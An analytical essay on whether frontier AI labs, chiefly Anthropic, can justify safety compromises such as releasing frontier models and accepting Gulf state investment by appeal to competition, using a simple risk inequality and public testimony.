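# Compromises that safety-focused AI labs have justified by competition

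## The argument from competition and two readings of it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the leaders of several say these systems could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all warned that advanced AI might help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developers' control. Each has published a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more dangerous. The three compete with each other, and with developers that make weaker safety commitments, for customers, researchers, investment and computing power.

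Since 2023 these labs have made decisions that critics regard as retreats from their own stated caution. Anthropic took investment from Gulf states, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons, OpenAI gave its safety testers less time, and each has loosened some written commitment. The labs' leaders usually say that if they had refused, their lab would have fallen behind and a less careful competitor would have gained ground. This is the competitive-necessity defence, the claim that a lab had to accept a compromise to keep its place at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the developers that build them.

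### Why careful labs build what they warn about

The three labs differ in how much they emphasise safety when they describe themselves. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter warned that the late stages of AI development could become a race with no time for precautions. The charter promised that if a careful project came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Google DeepMind has had a technical safety team since the mid-2010s, but it is part of a company that sells many other things. Anthropic emphasises safety most. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 and gave safety as the company's reason for existing. The organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public protest of November 2026, write that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". "Uniquely" is a bit strong given OpenAI's charter, but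 most of the argument about safety and competition does concern Anthropic.

Anthropic has justified building frontier models partly by the needs of safety research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argued that many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people with access to them can produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

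That argument justifies access to strong models but does not, by itself, justify selling them or trying to be first. Labs do have to pay for computing, though, and that money comes from customers and investors.

The other part of the answer is what happens if the careful people stay out. *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument depends on that condition being true.

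Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* puts even more weight on the argument from competition. Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at a large funder of AI safety work and joined Anthropic in November 2025. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology destroys humanity's future. He thinks AI's ordinary medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may develop it anyway. He also notes that this argument easily leads to bad reasoning, as when someone reasons that the technology is coming regardless and simply wants "to be part of the action".

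### The race to the top

Anthropic competes at the frontier hoping to make its own models safer and to set safety standards that other labs feel pressed to match. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presented it as a middle way. He argued that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

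Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave the fullest account of how a lab's pull on its rivals should work. According to Amodei, a lab publishes its safety techniques and other companies adopt them. It also shares detailed analyses of risk, which helps the public oversee the whole industry. Most importantly, it attracts good people. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press, and he denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

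The mechanism is plausible, and Amodei is well placed to have seen it, but he also has the most to gain from its being true, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The most visible possible success is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That order is consistent with a leader influencing its rivals. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 essay on Philipp Dubach's blog, offers another explanation that fits equally well: large labs under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel. The essay also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. Amodei believes nearly the opposite, that the leading company influences the others most.

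Amodei admits that the strategy has a cost. He writes that it works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October 2026 exchange with the advocate Nathan Calvin in which Amodei said that it works only for a company at the frontier. The two remarks are consistent if the frontier includes more than first place. In that case, a lab can give up some ground and keep its influence, and "we would have fallen behind" is no longer a complete excuse, because it leaves out whom the lab would have fallen behind and by how much.

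### The defence as an inequality

Laid out as premises, the competitive-necessity defence runs like this:

1. Rivals will go ahead whatever this lab does.
2. The lab needs the compromise to keep its position at the frontier.
3. That position lowers risk by more than the compromise raises it.
4. The compromise does not push rivals to go further than they otherwise would.

A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Risk here is the chance, in percentage points, that AI from any developer causes a catastrophe. It is R if the lab has dropped out of the frontier and R − b if the lab is still there, so b is the risk reduction from the lab's presence. The lab stays at the frontier with probability p if it refuses the compromise and a higher probability, p + g, if it accepts. Accepting also does direct harm, d, and further harm, s, through the way rivals respond.

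Refusing therefore leaves an expected risk of R − pb. Accepting leaves R − (p + g)b + d + s. Subtract one from the other and the compromise lowers total risk only if

g × b > d + s

Both R and p have dropped out. The lab needs to know how much the compromise affects its position and how much its position affects everyone else. It does not need to know how dangerous AI is overall or how secure its own position is.

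As an invented example, suppose the compromise raises the lab's chance of staying at the frontier by 20 percentage points (g = 0.2), and its presence there lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 points (b = 2). The left side is then 0.4 points. If the direct harm is 0.1 point, the compromise lowers total risk only when s is below 0.3. If rivals respond mildly, with s = 0.1, the right side is 0.2 and total risk falls by 0.2 points. If they respond more strongly, with s = 0.4, the right side is 0.5 and total risk rises by 0.1 point.

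Nobody has measured s. Measuring it would require knowing what each rival would have done if the lab had refused, which rivals do not publish. Because a lab has several rivals, s could easily be larger than d. If five of them each respond with a step that adds 0.08 points, s is 0.4, even though each step is smaller than the lab's compromise.

The assumptions about s and b are also in tension. A lab that says "they will do it anyway" treats s as roughly zero, since rivals whose conduct is fixed cannot respond to anything, but the race to the top requires rivals who respond a great deal. If they watch the leader closely enough to copy its safeguards, they presumably also notice when it drops one. A defender could reply that the pressures are different, because job candidates reward a lab for visible good practice, and no candidate turns down an offer because a competitor has relaxed its rules.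 That is partly fair, but copying a safeguard costs money and dropping one saves it, so it would be surprising if rivals followed only the improvements.

The left side is also open to doubt. Labs talk as if everything depended on the compromise, but a single funding round or release date may change the lab's prospects only slightly. If g is 0.05 in the example above, g × b is 0.1 point, which the direct harm alone is enough to cancel.

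Carlsmith attempts roughly this weighing for b, without numbers. He weighs the useful things that a frontier lab is well placed to do, such as studying frightening behaviour in its models, sharing the results and supporting good regulation, against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race. He comes out in favour of Anthropic, though less confidently than he would like, and he disclosed that he was about to work there. He points out that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead, which makes b harder to estimate than it looks. He is also wary of any case for the company that relies on its doing these good things when they would seriously hurt its commercial success. This worry matters a lot for the defence, because much of a careful lab's value at the frontier lies in what it would do at a dangerous moment, when the right action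 might be ruinously expensive. Each compromise it makes under commercial pressure is some evidence that it would not accept that expense, so b ought to be revised downwards as the compromises add up.

### The racing charge and the constrained-actor account

People look at the same decisions and disagree about what kind of lab made them. One view, the racing charge, is that a lab's safety mission serves to justify racing, so the lab behaves much like its rivals. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is the bluntest version. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the statement was led by the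 Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose newsletter they write. It was published the day before Anthropic's share offering, which raised more than $81 billion, and more than 1,000 people have signed it.

The unusual mix of signatories is informative. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon became known online for urging that it go faster. They can hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead. A few of the other signatories have founded AI companies. The statement makes its accusation in a few sentences and includes no evidence, so it has to be judged against the record.

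A more careful version of the charge does not require anyone to be lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race", with two profitable quarters behind it and a share offering ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the picture of a company dragged along by others. The argument can be taken further, because there is always some rival, so a lab can always plead competitive necessity, whether or not the plea is true in the case at hand. Sincere people who accept this defence every time will behave much as cynics would. They will also have brought extra talent and money into the race, because their reputation for caution attracts both.

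If the racing charge is right, we should expect a lab to keep its commitments only until they start to hurt it. Its release schedule and terms should gradually become more like those of its competitors. It should keep making compromises when it is ahead, cite competition mainly after critics complain, and rarely restore safeguards it has dropped.

The constrained-actor account is the view that a lab wants to be more careful but is limited by what rivals do, and is careful where competition allows. The best support for this view comes from employees of several labs. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government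 to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. People who only wanted to race would have little reason to ask for that, though signing a request is much easier than slowing down.

The argument describes a collective-action problem. A lab that stops alone loses its income, many of its staff and its influence, while the others carry on. It may therefore sincerely want a rule that binds every lab, yet refuse to follow that rule alone. Carlsmith observes that some participants say they would charge ahead no matter what anyone else did. Restraint cannot be reciprocal with such people, which complicates the argument that a lab should hold back in the hope that others in its position will reason the same way. He still thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

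If this account is right, a lab should take precautions on its own when they would barely weaken its competitive position, and campaign for binding rules when the precautions would set it back a lot. It should use some of any lead it gains to improve safety, and its compromises should be narrow. Amodei's September 2026 proposals made the same division between acting alone and coordinating. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei wrote that limits on the pace of progress needed coordination across the industry, with government support, and that a further step needed coordination between countries. A critic will notice that the most burdensome measures all depend on others acting. One would expect this division from a company constrained by competition, but also from one that has found a respectable reason to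 keep going.

Karpf's point about the lead is a difficulty for this account but does not refute it. A company that is three months ahead can lose first place by pausing for three months, so even a leader is under pressure from the company behind it. Still, the leader has more slack than anyone else, and how it uses that slack is better evidence of its intentions than anything it does while trailing. Under heavy pressure, a compromise is to be expected on either reading, so the fact that a lab compromised does not show which is correct.

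The two readings also do not cover every position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation demands. On that view, the constrained-actor account could describe Anthropic accurately and still not be a defence of it.

### METR's conditions and four questions for the cases

The people who designed the first safety frameworks expected labs to defend compromises as competitively necessary, and tried to say when that defence would be legitimate. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, which are commitments to stop building or releasing stronger models when protective measures are inadequate. Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023, and removed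 its promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) has a section on the problem that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rush forward.

METR responded by allowing an exception with demanding conditions. A developer might continue past its own limits if it believed the risk from other developers' continued scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments towards immediate limits on everyone, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. The danger it declared would have to be present rather than hypothetical, and include the danger from its own systems. The developer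 would have to be accountable for the decision. Testing for dangerous abilities would continue throughout.

Those conditions are useful because they are demanding. A company that only wants to keep up with its competitors will be reluctant to tell a government that its own product might cause a catastrophe. But METR wrote them for an extreme case, and it would be unreasonable to require such a declaration before a lab accepts an investor. The underlying standard is still useful for smaller compromises. A lab should try the alternatives, say openly what it is giving up, and answer for it. Together with the inequality, that standard suggests four questions to ask about each decision.

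A lab that cites competition may be responding to what a rival has done or to what it expects the rival to do. Outsiders can check a competitor's published policy or released model. A forecast is weaker evidence, and it can also be self-fulfilling. If two labs each shorten their testing because each expects the other to, neither is responding to anything that has happened, but each lab's shorter testing then becomes evidence for the other's forecast.

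The question about g is whether the lab needed the compromise. The best evidence that it didn't is a comparable lab that refused and kept its competitive position, or the same lab doing well before it compromised. It also matters whether the lab had other options, such as a different investor, a later date or a narrower release. Companies tend to describe an advantage, such as being able to do something faster or more cheaply, as a necessity.

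If a lab announces a compromise in advance, states the competitive reason and admits what it is giving up, others can challenge its reasoning while the decision can still change. An explanation given after a leak comes too late for this. A public retreat may give rivals an excuse to retreat as well, which would increase s, but if the lab keeps the compromise secret, outsiders cannot test its defence at all.

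Did the lab limit the compromise and reverse it when the pressure fell? Both d and s grow with time, so a relaxation that lasts a month differs from one that becomes standard practice. Pressure can fall because the lab pulls ahead, a rival tightens its own rules, or a law binds everyone. After that, the original justification for leaving the safeguard off no longer applies. If the pressure has not fallen, it is too early to tell whether the lab will reverse the compromise, and the lack of a reversal should not count against the lab.

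## Anthropic's move from holding Claude back to competing at the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and kept it from the public for almost a year. By spring 2024, the company was advertising a new Claude as the leader of the field. Many people who had supported Anthropic believed it had promised not to do that.

### The first Claude

In 2022 Anthropic was mainly a research group. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in that year's Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, that products might come later. She also said Anthropic had become a public benefit corporation, which can legally put a stated public mission ahead of profit, so that shareholders would have little ground to sue if it held back a language model that seemed unsafe for further study. In the same interview her brother Dario said Anthropic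 should not race ahead or build far bigger models than other labs, but should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* described the initial release as a closed beta with two versions of the assistant. Anthropic explained the timing that month in *Core views on AI safety*. It said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It had therefore used Claude for safety research first, and began deploying it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

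This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Anthropic claimed that releasing Claude would change little once the public had something similar, not that it had to release Claude to survive. In the inequality, d and s had become small, so even a small benefit could justify a release. Outsiders could check much of this because anyone could try ChatGPT. But the argument only works for a lab that is behind, because the lab with the best model can't point to a better public one.

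Dario Amodei later described the decision more dramatically. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that after another company released its model and the race began, Anthropic felt free to release its own. *Core views* warns about competitive races in general but does not say they were why Anthropic held Claude back. The two accounts are compatible, and both fit the dates.

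### What the delay cost and what it bought

Amodei called the wait "very commercially expensive" and said it had probably kept Anthropic from leading in consumer AI. He may be right, though nobody can know whether a chatbot from a small, little-known company would have caught on as ChatGPT did.

Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite the delay. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Amodei said that revenue was rising fairly quickly though the company had not focused on sales. Seven months later it had a model roughly as good as OpenAI's best public one. This suggests that g, the effect of going first on a lab's chances of staying at the frontier, was small in 2022. It may be larger now. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, estimated that a frontier model then cost about $100 million and asked how Anthropic would keep up once rivals were spending $10 billion on a training run. A company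 that has to raise that much has less room to give up customers.

Amodei estimates that because Anthropic held Claude back, "probably the world gained a few months". The time from spring to ChatGPT's launch at the end of November was eight months at most, and Anthropic would have needed some of that to turn a research model into a product. His estimate assumes that rivals would have reacted to Claude as strongly as they did to ChatGPT. That is plausible, and if one launch can prompt such a reaction, postponing it has some value. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described ChatGPT as "a starting gun" for Chinese developers, who were by then trying very hard to catch up.

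There is no evidence that holding Claude back delayed ChatGPT. Some commenters suspect that OpenAI staff had heard about Claude and released ChatGPT sooner because of it. This is a guess, but a lab can withhold a model more easily than it can hide that the model exists, which limits what this kind of restraint can achieve.

The value of a few months' delay also depends on how people use the time. Anthropic used the unreleased Claude for safety research, and in December 2022 it presented Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow a written set of principles. Nobody has shown that other labs used the time to prepare.

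### The pitch deck and Claude 3

In a leaked pitch deck that the press reported on in 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic therefore seems to have planned to compete for the lead.

Amodei was less blunt in public but open about the direction. When Patel asked about the $10 billion training runs, he said that Anthropic could drop back if the frontier became too expensive, though he doubted that it would learn enough from research on weaker models. The alternative was to "just accept the trade offs", which he thought were better than they looked because of the race to the top. He also hoped that labs or governments would agree to slow down once the dangers became serious. Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI who might later leave and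 start something of their own. Amodei replied that building frontier models has many side effects, including more demand for chips and talent, and that much of this would have happened without Anthropic but "some of it wouldn't". He was in effect conceding that s is above zero, which labs rarely do.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In its announcement, the company said that the largest version, Opus, beat its peers on most common benchmarks and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The company also hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

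Claude 3 Opus's benchmark scores were less impressive than Anthropic's wording suggested. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a 2024 post and discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, pointed out that most of the comparisons used the original GPT-4 from a year earlier. GPT-4 Turbo, released by OpenAI the previous November, did better than Opus on every benchmark where both had scores. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher results for GPT-4 Turbo. Opus may well have led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4 Turbo had no published score there. One commenter tested both models on 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3.

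A critic in the same discussion argued that Anthropic had misled people either way. If Claude 3 did not outperform its peers, the announcement was wrong, and if it did, Anthropic was pushing the frontier after suggesting that it would not. Defenders answered that a lab can match a rival's year-old model and still be slightly behind. That is a fair defense of the model, but rivals and their investors also react to headlines, so a lab that says it is in the lead adds to the competitive pressure whether or not it is. The reason Anthropic gave in 2023, that the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed, cannot justify a release that it advertises as ahead of that state of the art.

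*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a later LessWrong post, defended the release on different grounds. It argued that if OpenAI clearly had the best model, investors would expect it to charge high prices and would invest heavily in it. When several labs have comparable models, investors cannot tell which will win, so they split their money and expect lower profits. On this view, a strong Claude slows the race by making it less profitable. This holds only if total investment stays roughly fixed, and it has not, as the size of Anthropic's own share offering shows.

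### The disputed promise

Anthropic is not known to have published any promise to stay behind its rivals. *Core views* comes closest, stating that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress. It also announced that Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if safety standards could be met. This plan became Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), which made scaling depend on the company's own safeguards rather than on what competitors had already released.

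The evidence for a promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". He said this in an online remark that survives in other people's quotations.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled in the Claude 3 discussion that he had spoken with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. As he understood the policy, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best models to the public and wait for someone else to move first. He thought the first two Claudes fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

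More testimony appeared in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the RSP. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects much of it. Ruben Bloom, who has helped run LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less, and that the RSP later replaced this as the reassurance. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind the forum, also believes that Anthropic broke a promise, but concedes that the evidence is largely private and looks ambiguous from outside. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare, made a weaker claim. He said Anthropic gave a strong impression that it would not push the frontier, and benefited from that impression, though its official position did not strictly entail it. Mowshowitz had the same impression and complains that Anthropic let it stand while people made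 career decisions based on it.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denies there was any such promise. In the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he said that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined in 2023 and had never heard one. By his account, people said that Anthropic wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, but these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". He attributed the rest to an honest miscommunication that grew as people passed it on. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who saw that employee's words in private, said the participant had misdescribed them.

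Hubinger is reliable on what he heard himself, but he cannot settle what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern. Both describe conversations with Amodei himself, so rumour is a poor explanation for their accounts. Their versions are narrower than the slogan that later circulated. Both concern what Anthropic would release, so training a stronger model in private would not have broken either. Moskovitz's version also includes the word "meaningfully", so Claude 3 might not have broken it. Most likely, Amodei described a real policy of following other labs, and his listeners took it as more binding than he intended. That would mean he did not lie, but it would not excuse Anthropic for failing to correct the misunderstanding. Weeks after the Claude 3 launch, people on both sides of the argument were still complaining that the company had not clarified its position.

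The pitch deck seems to prove that Amodei told investors one thing and safety advocates another. Gwern thinks the two could be consistent, because Anthropic and one rival might get so far ahead that nobody else would find it worth competing, while Anthropic still let the rival release first. Critics doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell the better product. Gwern answered that OpenAI had raised even more while telling investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation". His reading is possible, but it requires "anyone" in the deck to exclude Anthropic's main competitor, which would be strange in a fundraising pitch.

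### Futile or never binding

People who think restraint is futile argue that Anthropic held back a product that might have started the race, but OpenAI released one anyway, so Anthropic lost the consumer market in exchange for a few months' delay. One commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that almost no commercial organisation with more than three or four people could keep a promise not to advance the state of the art, so it was a mistake to believe one.

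Critics take the same dates as evidence that the restraint never bound Anthropic. It lasted until a competitor acted, and no written commitment would have prevented Anthropic from ending it sooner. When staying behind competitors became unattractive, the company stopped doing so without announcing a change.

The first lesson is overstated. One lab could not hold back the others by waiting, but Anthropic waited and remained a leading developer, so the episode is poor evidence that a careful lab has to release first. Critics should grant that keeping Claude private in 2022 was a real sacrifice, and that Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, in 2026. If Anthropic waited to avoid starting a race, it also made sense to stop waiting once one was underway.

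However, ChatGPT's release does not explain why Anthropic claimed the lead in 2024, because the race was already under way in 2023, when Anthropic was releasing models weaker than GPT-4. Perhaps a company that needed billions of dollars could no longer settle for selling the second-best product. That defence of competitive necessity would be plausible, but Anthropic's announcement gave only the general case for being at the frontier and did not mention any earlier policy. Outsiders therefore never had the chance to ask whether Anthropic needed to abandon one.

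By April 2026 Mowshowitz could write that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were "very clearly the frontier".

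## Anthropic accepts investment from Gulf states

Training frontier models costs far more than Anthropic could earn in its early years, and Gulf monarchies control some of the world's largest pools of capital. Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024. A year later, Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and funds from both countries have since become shareholders.

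### The sale of FTX's shares in 2024

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had paid $500 million for Anthropic shares before it went bankrupt. In March 2024, FTX's administrators were selling the stake, about 8% of Anthropic, to repay customers. The Block, citing a CNBC story based on anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One source said Anthropic's executives cited national security. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* noted that Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but had the right to reject buyers.

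They did not stop Abu Dhabi from investing. Filings in the bankruptcy case that month showed that a subsidiary of Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, was buying about $500 million of the shares. It is not clear why Anthropic considered one Gulf monarchy a security risk but not its neighbour.

Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic turned the Saudis away or let Abu Dhabi in. The proceeds went to FTX's customers, so neither decision affected Anthropic's funding. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if refusing meant losing funding.

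### Amodei's memo of July 2025

Amodei explained the new policy in a Slack message to staff, which WIRED obtained and reported on in July 2025. He began with the "truly giant amount of capital" in the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more", according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. Anthropic's latest funding round, in March 2025, had raised $3.5 billion and valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By his estimate, the region had more to invest than Anthropic was worth, though Anthropic could hope for only a fraction of it.

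Amodei wrote that access to this capital would be a great help "if we want to stay on the frontier". This is a softer form of the competitive-necessity defence, because it presents the capital as an advantage, which a company can survive without.

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Dario Amodei conceding that the investment would "enrich dictators". He added, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" would be "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

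Amodei also proposed limiting the Gulf investors to a purely financial stake, with no control over the company. He distinguished this from putting data centres or advanced chips in the region, which Anthropic had opposed. He said the company was changing course because its rivals had already made their own deals in the Gulf. He argued that a lab that held out alone would put itself at a disadvantage without preventing anything.

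The memo is unusually frank for a chief executive. It partly meets METR's standard of openness, because Amodei told staff about the plan before the Gulf funds had joined a round, when objections could still affect the decision. The public learned of the plan only because someone leaked the memo.

The remark about bad people is the weakest part of his argument. Anthropic's executives had cited national security in 2024, which is a concern about what a foreign government might learn, influence or build. They had not said that a company must make sure no bad person ever profits from it, and hardly anyone thinks so. The difficulty of running a business on that principle does not answer the national security objection.

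Press reaction was mostly hostile. Futurism called the memo a "major reversal" and accused Amodei of choosing money over conscience. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) was more sympathetic and called the dilemma troubling but potentially unavoidable. "Reversal" is partly right, since Anthropic was now seeking Gulf money and had not done so before. But the memo named the Emirates and Qatar, not Saudi Arabia, and an Abu Dhabi fund had been able to buy a stake the previous year.

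### What the Gulf funds bought

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined the first round after the memo. The other main Gulf investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm that Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched in 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for MGX to 2023, when Abu Dhabi decided after ChatGPT's launch that it needed a dedicated AI fund. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser. His role makes MGX an odd partner for Anthropic, which had turned down another Gulf state over national security.

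EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, reported QIA's first investment and that MGX co-led the February 2026 round. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund, published a list of investors in the May round that includes MGX among the significant investors but omits QIA. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA did take part. According to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, MGX then bought more shares in the public offering.

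| Date | Financing | Gulf investors | Size of the Gulf part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F, $13 billion | QIA | Unknown |
| February 2026 | Series G, $30 billion | MGX, as a co-lead | Probably under $1 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H, $65 billion, including $15 billion of earlier commitments | MGX and QIA | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Public offering, $93.5 billion | MGX | Unknown |

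The estimate for February comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Two days before the announcement, its sources said MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars" to a round that would exceed $20 billion. The round came to $30 billion, so if MGX's part stayed below $1 billion, it was at most about 3% of the total. The title "co-lead" suggests a larger role, but at least four other firms shared it, and AllMind lists GIC and the investment firm Coatue as the leads.

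That small sum is hard to reconcile with the gain MGX now claims. A spokesperson put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion on the first day of trading. According to the Chinese business news outlet 界面 (Jiemian, 2026), a gain of that size would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. For $1 billion invested in February, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, to gain $20 billion, the shares would have to reach 21 times their February price. Anthropic would then be worth about $8 trillion, more than eight times its May valuation.

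So MGX must have put in several billion dollars in other rounds, or it holds older and much cheaper shares. Varghese writes that MGX already owned a stake before February. EnterpriseAM names QIA as the only known Middle Eastern backer before then, but this overlooks Mubadala's purchase from FTX. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, and Anthropic's valuation has risen more than fiftyfold since that sale. If the FTX shares ended up with MGX, they could account for much of the gain. This is a guess, but it matters for judging the memo. If it is right, much of Abu Dhabi's profit would come from a sale that brought Anthropic no money and took place a year before Amodei wrote to his staff.

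The limit on control is easier to check, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public offering, sets out the voting rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares, mostly for strategic business partners, normally have none. Under these rules, no outside investor can outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. But the founders' share dates only from the offering, so it did not protect the company when the Gulf funds first invested.

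MGX's stake is also small compared with Amazon's. If it is worth a little over $20 billion, it would be roughly 2% of Anthropic at a $965 billion valuation. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company in June.

### The Gulf deals of OpenAI and xAI

Amodei was right that rivals had moved first. Before MGX was known to have invested in Anthropic, it joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has since co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. Musk's companies have other backers in the region, including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and a second Emirati company, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

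In May 2025, two months before the memo, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42, a co-founder of MGX, would build. OpenAI had both Gulf shareholders and a plan to run large amounts of AI hardware in the Gulf, whereas Amodei was proposing only to take Gulf investment.

This supports Anthropic on two points. Its competitive reason rested on deals that outsiders could check, not on a forecast of what rivals might do. Its compromise was also narrower than OpenAI's, as one would expect of a lab giving up only what it thought it had to. The harm from rivals following Anthropic's example, s in the inequality, was probably small too, because they had already taken Gulf money.

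Until it sought Gulf investment, Anthropic could show investors, governments and its own recruits that a frontier lab did not need money from autocracies. By February 2026, MGX had stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Google is a poor substitute as an example because it can pay for AI from its other businesses. Anthropic gave up a standard because its rivals had not adopted it, which is the opposite of what the race to the top requires.

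### Whether Anthropic needed the money

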